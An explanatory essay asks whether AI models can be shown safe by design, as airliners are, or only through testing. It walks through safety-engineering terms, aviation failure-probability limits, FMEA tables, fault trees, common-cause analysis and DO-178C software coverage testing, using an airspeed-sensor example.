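# Can AI systems be made safe by design, as aircraft are, or does their safety rest on testing?

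## What do "safe by design" and "safe by testing" mean?

A system is safe by design when its engineers can show, before it runs and without relying on tests, that it is safe because of how they built it. In behavioural testing, a tester gives the system inputs and judges its outputs or actions, without needing to know how it works inside. Most engineering combines the two. Aircraft makers analyse a design on paper for the ways it could fail, and they also run engines on test stands and fly prototypes. Developers of large AI models depend far more on testing, because a model's behaviour comes from training and engineers don't write it themselves. Engineers and policymakers disagree about whether these developers can still show that a model is safe for a stated use.

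People in that debate usually compare AI with aviation. On 17 September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, wrote that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. She argued that neither passengers nor crew would board a plane without the thousands of standards and regulations that govern how firms build and service aircraft and how airports and airspace run. Two days earlier Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had told a conference that some accidents are unavoidable with any new technology. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that he described the US aviation regulator and the US crash investigator as models to copy.

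The comparison with aircraft is appealing because commercial flight has such a good safety record. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US science academies, gives the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

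But Teo's post is about aviation's rules and the public trust they earn, while Altman's remarks are about learning from its accidents. Neither discusses what engineers can work out before an aircraft's first flight. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, comes closer. It acknowledges that structured safety arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

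### The vocabulary of safety engineering

A machine can be reliable but unsafe. Suppose a hospital pump drips a drug into a patient's vein at whatever rate a nurse types in. The nurse means to type 5 millilitres an hour but types 50. The pump accurately delivers 50 all night, and the patient dies. No part of the pump broke, and it would have done the same on any other night.

In the usual terms, the death is the harm, and the hazard is the state that can lead to harm in the conditions of use, here a pump running at a rate the patient cannot survive. A failure occurs when a part or function stops doing what its makers require of it, and a failure mode is the way it fails, such as a motor jamming or a sensor reading too high. Reliability concerns how seldom failures occur. An unreliable pump can also be safe. For example, a pump that stops and sounds an alarm twice a night may be quite safe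 if the patient can miss the drug for a few minutes.

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must and must not do. This pump's specification might read "deliver the rate entered, to within 2 per cent". Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and the pump passes. Validation checks whether the specification is the right one, and this one fails because it sets no maximum rate. Car makers have a separate standard for such problems, ISO 21448. According to the National Academies, it covers risks that arise when a system operates as intended but encounters situations beyond its capabilities, or misuse that its makers could have foreseen.

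Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash can both count as serious risks. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context. The National Academies, adapting an international standard, define a system as safe once its risk falls below that level. Safety in this sense is a matter of degree and never complete. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company's choices can make the risks very small but never exactly zero.

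Finally, assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety. It differs from safety itself, since the hospital's pump could be safe with no documentation, or dangerous despite extensive but mistaken documentation.

### Safe for what, and shown when?

Tolerable risk depends on the setting, so "safe" means little without a specified use. The National Academies note that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service. Industrial standards similarly grade their requirements from 1 to 4. The traffic lights at a crossing might need level 1, while an airliner's electronic flight controls need level 4, which requires more redundancy, stricter testing and tighter limits on design and operation.

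Writers on AI have adopted this usage. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means only that the system does not pose unacceptable risk.

Operating conditions, meaning the range of situations in which a system may be used, are harder to state for a large language model than for a pump. The pump's maker can list the drugs, patients and wards it is for, but a general-purpose model has no such list. The National Academies observe that the range for such a model exists only implicitly, as whatever its training or test data happened to cover, which makes it hard to describe from a safety point of view. A firm that uses the model to sort its invoices can state operating conditions, but a developer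 who opens the same model to the public can do so only in very broad terms.

People also confuse three claims when they call a model safe. The first is that its risk is below the tolerable level, whether or not anyone knows it. The second is that someone has shown this. The third is that someone showed it before the model went into use, which is the most demanding claim and matters most to the first users. Ten years of use without harm might show that a pump is safe, but patients in the early years bore the risk before that evidence existed.

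Altman's plan to learn quickly from accidents yields that late kind of evidence. He later explained, according to Financial Express' *‘Trust us’*, that he hoped quick learning from small accidents might spare the industry anything as bad as a plane crash. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, said in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that aviation learnt through accidents, but AI developers should not wait for a catastrophe before they build their safety architecture. He recommends rigorous testing before high-risk systems are deployed. Such testing and design analysis both aim to show safety before use, but they do so in different ways.

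### Training and programming

The maker of the pump can fix its specification with one sentence: "The pump shall refuse any rate above the listed maximum for the drug." A programmer then writes a line of code that looks up the maximum in a table and refuses any higher rate. A reviewer can compare the line with the sentence and work out from the code, without switching the pump on, what happens when the rate exactly equals the maximum or when the table has no entry for a drug. The possible errors in the line are few enough to list: a wrong number in the table, a mix-up of units, or a comparison the wrong way round.

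Now suppose the maker uses a neural network instead, so that the pump can also catch rates that are below the maximum but wrong for the patient. The engineers make three main choices. They pick an architecture, which fixes how many computing units the network has and how they connect. They collect data, perhaps a million past prescriptions, each labeled sound or dangerous. And they set a training objective, usually a loss function, which turns the network's errors on those examples into a single number.

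A training program, not the engineers, sets the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what the network does with an input. The weights typically start out random. The program feeds in some examples, computes the loss, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If L is the loss and η is a small step size, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w. The program repeats this many times over millions or billions of weights.

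The trained model may catch dangerous prescriptions very well, but no line in it corresponds to the sentence about the listed maximum, because that requirement was supplied only through labels on examples. For this reason the National Academies describe machine learning as "not specification driven", and they find most of the established methods for checking safety software incompatible with it. They add that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even a network with no errors on its training data is not guaranteed to be correct on new inputs.

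Image recognition illustrates how far machine learning is from the standards for critical software. An error rate of 5 per cent is excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, whereas those standards call for failure rates below one in a billion. The first figure is for mislabelled pictures and the second is for subsystem failures, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is still enormous. The National Academies conclude that statistical learning alone cannot close it, and that designers must therefore build systems that can cope with considerable uncertainty in what they perceive.

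Developers build language models in the same way, on a far larger scale. They first train the model to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. They then train it for particular tasks, with labelled examples or with rewards for good results.

Developers often sum this up by saying that they grow models rather than build them. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who calls the technology "more akin to something grown than something made". 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us", 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, attacks the phrase as a way of shifting responsibility. Replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it points out that people choose the loss function, the data and the optimiser (the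 procedure that adjusts the weights), and can switch the training off. It adds that a system may be controllable even if nobody can explain it.

Both points are fair, and the second will matter a good deal for safeguards around a model. But controlling how a model is trained gives less assurance than knowing how the trained model will behave. A developer who chose the loss function knows what training rewarded, but cannot deduce from that choice how the finished model will respond to an input unlike anything in the training data. The pump's refusal, by contrast, follows directly from its line of code.

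### Two ways of being unable to read the weights

The complaint that nobody can read a model's weights runs together two quite different situations.

The developer of a neural network can read every weight in it but doesn't know which weights matter for which behaviour, or what they would do in a case that nobody has tried. The National Academies say that engineers can see that image networks extract informative features but struggle to determine how a network defines those features, so nobody can inspect the internals for gaps and errors.

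In the other case, the customer does not have the weights. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that a developer may release the weights for anyone to download, or may only let customers send inputs and receive outputs through an interface. A hospital that rents a model through such an interface cannot examine the weights, however skilled its staff.

The remedies also differ. A contract, a law or an auditor can address the customer's lack of access. Amodei proposes, for instance, that AI companies take in outside evaluators with access like that of employees. These evaluators could look at the model's numbers but would still face the developer's problem of explaining them. Only research can solve that problem, and interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. The developer's situation is the stronger test of whether anyone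 can show that a model is safe, because the developer also has the training data, the training records and the power to retrain.

### An argument that testing is not enough

These facts suggest a short argument:

1. To make a thing safe by design, engineers must know how it can fail.
2. Nobody can derive from the weights of a large model how that model can fail.
3. Tests cover only some of the situations that the model will meet.
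4. So nobody can establish that such a model is safe.

Aircraft practice seems to support the premise that engineers must know how a system can fail. Engineers there use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which tabulates how each part can fail and what follows. But the premise doesn't specify how much they must know. If a valve downstream of the pump's motor caps the flow, the engineer needs to know that the motor can run too fast, but not every reason it might. It is much less clear whether anyone can build such a cap for a system that produces text or computer commands.

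What people can derive from weights depends on the state of research, which could change. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports a claim by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, that networks may be far easier to understand than his field has assumed, possibly in the near term. The article also says that the field is very far from a solution and that Cammarata may be wrong. It cites Anthropic's Chris Olah, who suggested that much of what goes on in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". One researcher's claim is thin evidence, but the argument still needs more than a lack of full understanding, because a developer might need to rule out only a few kinds of failure, and partial understanding could be enough for that.

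Tests cover only some situations, whether they are tests of AI models or of bridges. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with forty tonnes does not go on to try thirty-nine, because she can infer the result from the physics of the structure. It is unclear whether anything justifies a similar inference from the inputs that a tester tried on a model to the ones that nobody tried, and there is some reason for pessimism. The National Academies show two pictures of a school bus that look the same to a human eye. An image network called AlexNet labels the first correctly, but it labels the second, a copy with small changes to its pixels, an ostrich.

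The conclusion follows only if reading the weights and sampling behaviour are the only possible sources of evidence, and if combining them establishes no more than either does alone. It also leaves open how much confidence would count as "establishing" safety, and what the model would be used for. A hospital might use the same model to sort its post and to set the rates on its infusion pumps, and enough evidence to show that the model is safe for sorting post would be far from enough for setting pump rates.

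## How do aircraft engineers analyse a design for failures?

Engineers start analysing a new aircraft for failures while it is still mostly drawings. They list what the aircraft has to do, work out what would happen if each function failed, and decide how rare each failure must be. Then they go through the parts and calculate whether the design meets those limits. They repeat the analysis on the final design, and run tests where they cannot determine by analysis alone what a failure would do.

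EASA, the European regulator, requires that any catastrophic failure condition in a large aeroplane be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. This rule is paragraph 25.1309, which appears in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a matching rule, which it revised in August 2024. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to comply, and manufacturers may propose others.

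For detailed methods, the FAA refers manufacturers to two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body. ARP4754 covers how to develop aircraft systems, and ARP4761 covers how to assess their safety. The current edition of ARP4761 is *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). Its methods are mainly for aircraft, but SAE International says they may be useful in many other applications.

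Airspeed instruments are a good example of how the methods work. A forward-facing pitot tube catches the oncoming air, while small holes in the side of the fuselage, called static ports, sense the pressure of the surrounding air. A computer works out the speed, v, from the difference between the two pressures, which at low speeds is about ½ρv², where ρ is the density of the air. EASA requires an airspeed indicator at each pilot's station, so our example aircraft has two channels, one per pilot, each with its own tube, ports, computer and display. Real airliners usually carry a third, standby instrument, but the example is simpler without it at first.

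### Starting with functions

The first step is functional hazard assessment. Engineers take each function of the aircraft and consider what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. They can do this before they know which parts will perform the function, because a function such as showing the pilots the airspeed can fail in the same ways whether the designer picks a pitot tube or a laser.

Engineers look for failure conditions, which are the states that one or more failures can leave the aircraft in, given the phase of flight, the weather and anything else that makes matters worse. For example, one airspeed display might go blank, both might go blank, or both might show the wrong speed without alerting the pilots. Two wrong displays are worse than two blank ones because the pilots will act on them. If both read too high, the pilots may slow down until the aircraft stalls, meaning its wings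 no longer produce enough lift.

Engineers then put each failure condition into one of five classes. For each class, the FAA limits the condition's average probability per flight hour. This is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the fleet's life, divided by the fleet's total flight hours.

| Class | Typical effects | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
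| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, distress or possible injuries among passengers | About 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to work reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) |
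| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

An engineer might class one blank airspeed display as major, two blank displays as hazardous, and two wrong displays without a warning as catastrophic. She also has to define "wrong". EASA does this in its guidance for attitude displays, which show the aircraft's pitch and roll. It treats an error of more than 5 degrees in pitch or 10 degrees in roll as generally dangerous, and says that such an error without a warning should be "extremely remote", the highest probability allowed for hazardous conditions.

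A failure's class often depends on what the pilots do. A blank display is much less serious if they notice it and use the other one. A manufacturer that counts on this must check that the warning appears, that pilots recognise it, and that they have time to respond. The FAA does not think anyone can yet quantify the chance of pilot error, so this part of the analysis relies on judgement, simulators and flight tests. Its 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting pilots' response times, following a law that Congress passed after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

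Functional hazard assessment can work well even when a system is very complex internally. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind that is dangerous near the ground. Its software may be complex, but because it has one narrow function, it can fail in only a few ways: false alerts, misleading information or no prediction at all.

The procedure does not guarantee that the list of failure conditions is complete. The FAA says completeness takes experienced engineering judgement. The agency also warns against looking at each system alone, since several conditions that are minor or major separately can be hazardous or catastrophic together.

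### Where one in a billion came from

The limit for catastrophic failures goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. So they decided that all of a new aircraft's systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

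Adding up every possible catastrophe to check that total turned out to be impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The famous figure comes from a rough accident rate, a rough estimate of the share of accidents caused by aircraft systems, and an assumed number of failure conditions. Regulators have kept it because aircraft designed to meet it have been acceptably safe in service. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

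Suppose a thousand aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years. The fleet flies 90 million hours, so a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of ever occurring. The limit applies to each condition separately, so if the aircraft had a hundred such conditions, all exactly at the limit, about nine of these accidents would be expected over the fleet's life.

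The FAA will also not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience suggests that the failure can happen. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and engineers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. The FAA makes an exception only where any knowledgeable person would conclude that the failure would not occur, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for one.

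### Filling in a failure table

Once the limits are set, engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from each part and works upwards to the aircraft. Kaestner's software engineering lecture slides, *Safety*, describe it as a forward search from a failure to its effects. The table below covers the first airspeed channel. The causes are realistic, but the failure rates are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

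| Failure mode | Cause | Local effect | Effect on the aircraft | Detection | Rate per hour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads high | Ice blocks the static ports before a descent | Computer reports more than the true speed | Pilots or autopilot may slow towards a stall | Disagrees with channel 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Heat the ports |
| Reads low | An insect blocks the pitot tube but not its drain hole | Computer reports less than the true speed | Pilots or autopilot may fly too fast | Disagrees with channel 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Cover the tube on the ground and inspect it before flight |
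| Freezes | Ice blocks both the tube and its drain hole | Reading stays the same in level flight | Pilots may miss a real change of speed | None until the true speed changes | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Heat the tube and add an alarm for heater failure |
| Gives no output | A wire breaks | Computer receives no signal | One pilot loses the airspeed display | Display goes blank at once | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Switch the display to channel 2 |

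The table makes engineers consider failures they might otherwise skip. All four rows are ways the sensor can fail, but they need different remedies. A blank display is the most frequent of these failures and the easiest to handle. A frozen reading is the rarest, but in steady flight it matches the other channel, so comparing the two channels doesn't reveal the fault.

Another weakness in the detection column is that when two channels disagree, the pilots know that one is wrong but not which one. This is a good reason to add a third instrument, or a procedure for judging the speed from engine power and the angle of the nose.

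A row can also show that two protections depend on the same part. EASA requires a warning that sounds when the aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed by more than 6 knots. If that warning took its speed from channel 1 alone, the insect in the second row would make the display read low and also keep the warning silent. EASA's guidance rules out such designs unless the aircraft's own behaviour, such as shaking, would warn the pilots. An engineer who found this problem on paper could connect the warning to another speed source before manufacturing began.

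The FAA says that an FMEA table covering every component is not feasible for modern equipment full of microchips. For such equipment, engineers list the ways a whole function can fail, such as "sends the wrong speed", rather than the ways each transistor can fail. The FAA acknowledges that this makes the analysis less certain. Engineers can compensate by assuming that every failure of the unit produces the failure condition they are worried about.

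Engineers who list components usually cover only the main ways each can fail, but rarer failures can matter a great deal. The FAA gives the example of a short circuit in a wire that carries a signal past a monitor. The short comes and goes in a way that defeats the monitor, so a design that looks safe in the table of failures may be unsafe.

### Ranking failures by multiplication

FMEA is also common outside aviation. Kaestner lists cars, health care, food services and semiconductor manufacturing. Many teams in such industries give each row a risk priority number, which is the product of three scores from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A 10 means the most severe, the most frequent or the hardest to detect. The teams work on the rows with the highest numbers first.

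Suppose a hospital's engineers score two faults in a drug pump by multiplying ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A runaway motor could kill a patient, but it is rare and staff would probably notice it, so it scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. A flickering screen is a nuisance, but it happens often and is a little harder to catch, so it scores 3 × 7 × 4 = 84. If the engineers start with the highest score, they fix the screen before the motor.

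The usual criticism of multiplying the scores is that they are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so a product that treats it as twice as bad has no clear meaning. Occurrence scores have the same problem. If each step up the scale stands for a tenfold increase in frequency, the real risk rises tenfold with each step, but the product rises by half from 2 to 3 and by a ninth from 9 to 10.

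The products are also less precise than they look. The scale runs to 1,000, but multiplying three whole numbers from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 different products. If one engineer in the hospital scores detection of the runaway motor as 5, the motor's product rises from 60 to 100 and it ranks above the screen.

Aircraft engineers avoid most of this because they don't trade severity against the other scores. They use severity to set how improbable a failure condition must be, then estimate its probability in real units. A team that still uses risk priority numbers can get part of the same benefit by dealing with every fault that could kill someone before comparing those numbers.

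### Working backwards with a fault tree

Engineers use an FMEA table to examine failures one at a time, but catastrophes usually result from several failures together. To analyse these combinations, engineers use a fault tree. They start from the accident or failure condition, ask what could cause it directly, and repeat the question for each cause until they reach failures of single parts, which they can take from the FMEA table.

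For the airspeed example, the top of the tree might be "neither pilot has a correct airspeed":

- **Neither pilot has a correct airspeed** (needs both of the following)
  - **Channel 1 fails** (needs any one of the following)
    - reads high
    - reads low
    - freezes
    - gives no output
  - **Channel 2 fails** (needs any one of the following)
    - reads high
    - reads low
    - freezes
    - gives no output

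Engineers call a "needs any one" junction an OR gate and a "needs both" junction an AND gate. At an OR gate they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are all tiny. The four rates in the table add up to 10⁻⁵ per hour. A part with a constant failure rate λ fails within t hours with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. Each channel therefore has a probability of about 10⁻⁵ of failing in a one-hour flight.

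At an AND gate they multiply, provided that the failures are independent:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is a tenth of the limit of 10⁻⁹. The estimate is also conservative, since it assumes that blank displays are as dangerous as wrong ones.

The probability per hour of losing both channels also depends on the length of the flight. On a ten-hour flight, each channel fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁴, so both fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸. Dividing by ten hours gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is the limit. The hourly probability rises on longer flights, even though each channel is just as reliable, because a channel that fails early leaves the aircraft dependent on the other for longer.

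A cut set is a group of failures that together are enough to cause the event at the top of the tree. It is minimal if removing any one failure would leave the rest insufficient. This tree has sixteen minimal cut sets, because any of four failures in channel 1 can combine with any of four in channel 2. Each contains two failures, so no single failure in the tree causes the event.

Some failures stay hidden, which makes them more dangerous than their rates suggest. If a pitot tube's heater burns out and has no alarm, the crew may not notice until the aircraft meets ice. The danger then depends on the chance that the heater has already failed, which grows with the time between checks.

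The FAA gives an example with unnamed parts. A hidden failure occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is present can reach 4 × 10⁻³. A second failure, which would be catastrophic if the first were present, has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ during a flight of two and a half hours. The combined probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit. The FAA still counts the design as non-compliant because it wants the probability of a hidden failure like this to be no more than one in a thousand. While the failure is present, the aircraft is one further failure away from disaster without anyone knowing. Checks every 250 hours would reduce the probability to one in a thousand, but the FAA prefers a monitor that reports the failure immediately.

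### When both channels fail together

The figure of 10⁻¹⁰ holds only if the two channels fail independently. Suppose that 99 per cent of failures affect one channel and 1 per cent strike both. Ice might block both pitot tubes, for example, or a mechanic might leave the covers on both. The chance that both channels fail in a one-hour flight is now roughly

(0.01 × 10⁻⁵) + (0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷

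This is a thousand times the first estimate and a hundred times the limit. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared failures. The 1 per cent is only an illustration. To get below 10⁻⁹, no more than one failure in 10,000 could affect both channels.

Making the channels more reliable or adding another hardly helps. If the engineers halve each channel's chance of failure and the shared portion stays at 1 per cent, the total risk falls only to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. If they add a third channel of the same kind, the chance of three independent failures is a negligible 10⁻¹⁵. But ice that blocks two pitot tubes can probably block three, so the risk stays near 10⁻⁷.

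The design also breaks the rule against single failures. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of one another. If one cause can disable both channels, they count as one part.

Engineers use three studies, together called common-cause analysis, to look for shared causes of failure. In zonal safety analysis, they go through the aircraft area by area and check what lies close together. If the wires of both channels run through the same bundle, one chafing clamp might cut both. In particular risk analysis, they take events from outside the system, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, a fire or lightning, and trace everything that each could damage. In common mode analysis, they look for errors that the channels share, including mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance.

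Each study leads to its own remedies. The designer can route the wires along opposite sides of the fuselage, put the tubes where one bird cannot hit both, and connect their heaters to separate power supplies. The airline can bar one mechanic from servicing both channels on the same day. A standby instrument of a different design, with its own tube and no shared computer, protects against more shared causes of failure than a third copy of the same channel would.

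Shared design errors are the hardest of these to remove. If two computers run the same faulty program, both will fail in the same situation. Kaestner considers independence a reasonable assumption for mechanical and hardware failures but says it is difficult to achieve in software, even when different teams write the programs. Software also has no wear rate to enter in a fault tree, so manufacturers assure it mainly by strictly controlling how they develop and check it.

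Engineers can rarely measure whether the fraction of failures that are shared is one in 100 or one in 10,000, because shared failures are so uncommon in good equipment. Instead, they look for each plausible shared cause, remove it or limit its effects, and record why they think the remaining ones are acceptable. A figure of 10⁻¹⁰ from a fault tree is therefore only as believable as their much less precise argument that the failures are independent.

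### What the analysis takes for granted

All of these calculations need a specification, because the FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended". An airspeed channel is easy to specify, because it must report the speed to within a stated error. A part that meets a wrong specification, like the hospital pump with no maximum rate, never appears as a failure in the table. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers of complex systems to check separately that their requirements are complete and correct.

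The system must also divide into parts or functions that engineers can consider separately. The FAA expects a typical analysis to state the system's functions, boundaries and interfaces and to list its parts. The airspeed table can have separate rows for a blocked tube, a broken wire and a faulty computer because these are different faults in different places, and an engineer can trace the effect of each one to the display. She could not fill in such a table for a system in which every part contributed a little to every function.

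Engineers have to know how the parts can fail. They know the four failure modes of an airspeed sensor because aircraft have carried such sensors for generations and accident investigators have studied many of their failures. They have much less evidence about how a new kind of part can fail. Fault trees, common-cause studies and tests help uncover failure modes that the FMEA table missed, but Kaestner points out that none of these methods guarantees that engineers have found every important hazard.

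Engineers need measured failure rates to calculate the probability of a failure. The FAA wants rates from the service history of the same or similar parts in a similar environment, for the period after early defects have shown up and before the parts wear out. It says even these rates are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, so it writes its limits as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ and may accept a result three times as high. Engineers can work with an uncertain rate fairly easily, but failures with no stable rate are much harder to analyse.

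Finally, engineers must be able to justify treating failures as independent, which is partly an assumption about their causes. When a wire in channel 1 breaks by accident, the timing doesn't depend on whether channel 2 is working, but a saboteur might wait until channel 2 is out of order before cutting the wire. The FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage and similar deliberate acts, and SAE International's guidelines exclude security threats, so other standards and analyses have to cover them.

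If a manufacturer cannot validate an important assumption, the FAA allows it to compensate with extra caution in the analysis or the design. For example, engineers who don't know how often ice would block both pitot tubes can assume that it will, then show that the pilots could still land safely with the standby instrument. The engineers then need to know less about the tubes, but they must be sure that the standby instrument would survive the same ice.

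## Does aviation safety rest on design analysis alone?

Airliners are safe partly because engineers analyse their designs, but also because manufacturers control how programmers write the software, put engines and wings through severe physical tests, and change their designs after accidents. Some scholars think long experience in service justifies confidence in a new airliner more than analysis does.

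Accidents are rare. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board. IATA puts the fatality risk at 0.17 per million flights in 2025, compared with 0.06 in 2024 and a ten-year average of 0.12. A few large crashes can change this figure a lot from year to year. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* attributes most of the rise in deaths to two crashes.

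These figures cover accidents from every cause, including bad weather and pilot error. They show that flying is safe, but not how much of that safety comes from design analysis.

### Software without a failure rate

Fault trees work well for wires and heaters, which break at unpredictable moments but at rates engineers can measure. A program does not wear out. If it contains an error, it goes wrong exactly when the inputs reach that error, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur. Engineers cannot estimate this for an error they have not found. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues say in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001) that the usual statistical methods of quality control work well for physical devices but do not apply to software.

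Regulators therefore assess how a manufacturer developed its software instead of asking for a failure rate. The main standard is DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA. It sets objectives for each stage of the work, lists activities that can meet them, and describes the evidence that shows they have been met, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells manufacturers to satisfy every objective for the level assigned to their software.

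DO-178C has five software levels, which Verifysoft's *DO-178C Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* matches to the severity classes from functional hazard assessment. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists the testing for each level. Each level from C upwards includes the requirements of the level below.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | What the tests must cover |
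|---|---|---|
| E | No safety effect | Nothing |
| D | Minor | Every requirement |
| C | Major | Every statement in the code, plus abnormal inputs |
| B | Hazardous | Both outcomes of every decision in the code |
| A | Catastrophic | The separate effect of every condition in a decision, plus a check that the compiled program matches the source code |

Suppose the airspeed system is required to sound the overspeed warning if either channel reads too fast. The developers record which code carries out this requirement and which tests check it, so that a reviewer can trace from the requirement to the code and tests, and back. If a requirement has no test, nobody has checked that the code meets it. If some code never runs during the tests, the developers may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may do something that nobody asked for.

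Testers must write tests from the requirements, not from the code. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that testers who work from the code tend to treat whatever it does as correct. They would also never notice a requirement the programmer forgot.

The Level A criterion has the awkward name of modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. To meet it, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The overspeed warning has two conditions, one for each channel, and three tests are enough:

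| Test | Channel 1 too fast? | Channel 2 too fast? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Silence |
| 2 | Yes | No | Warning |
| 3 | No | Yes | Warning |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in channel 1, and the result changes, so channel 1 alone can trigger the warning. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for channel 2.

A tester using a weaker criterion might try only "neither channel too fast" and "both channels too fast". Those two tests produce both outcomes and make each condition both true and false. But a program with "and" mistakenly typed in place of "or" would also pass them, even though it would give no warning when only one channel read too fast. Tests 2 and 3 would catch this mistake.

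MC/DC is a compromise between thoroughness and the number of tests. A decision with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ possible combinations, but MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC could take as few as 37 tests. Decisions this large are uncommon, but Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of software from five airliner systems that found two with at least 36 conditions.

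Tests with complete coverage can still miss errors. For example, a programmer might type 60 when the warning should sound at 6 knots over the maximum speed. The three tests would still pass if the tester used speeds 100 knots over. Coverage also cannot show that a requirement is right, because the tests only check the code against the requirements.

A careful development process also doesn't demonstrate a low failure rate. Ladkin wrote in *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) that nobody had shown a reliable correlation between following a development-process model and the quality of the product. He was discussing general models for software firms, such as the Capability Maturity Model, so his criticism applies to DO-178C only by analogy.

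Ladkin reports that good practice at the time left less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. The best result he cites is 0.04 per thousand lines, or about four defects in a smart-card project of 100,000 lines. Those four might be harmless, but an engineer who knows only their approximate number cannot conclude that the program will fail dangerously less than once in a billion hours. Ladkin recommends mathematical methods that eliminate whole classes of error, together with measurements of the results, but he thinks developers should stop claiming such low failure rates.

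### What certification tests represent

Regulators also require physical tests, some of which destroy the part. Under US rules, an airliner's structure must withstand, for at least three seconds, one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Manufacturers usually show this for the wings by bending them in a rig. Engine makers release a fan blade while the engine runs at its highest permitted speed. For at least 15 seconds, the engine must contain the damage without catching fire, and its mountings must hold.

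Like the bridge test in the first section, the wing test gives engineers good reason to draw conclusions about loads they didn't test. They understand how a wing bends, so a wing that holds the greatest load should also hold smaller loads of the same kind. But the rig loads a new wing only a few times. An airliner's wing flexes on every flight for decades and may also corrode, so engineers need separate fatigue tests and inspections.

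The fan-blade test covers a violent event that engineers could hardly calculate in full detail. They release the blade whose loss they expect to be worst, assuming that an engine that withstands this would withstand the loss of any other blade. The test can show how an engine responds to a broken blade, but not how often blades will break.

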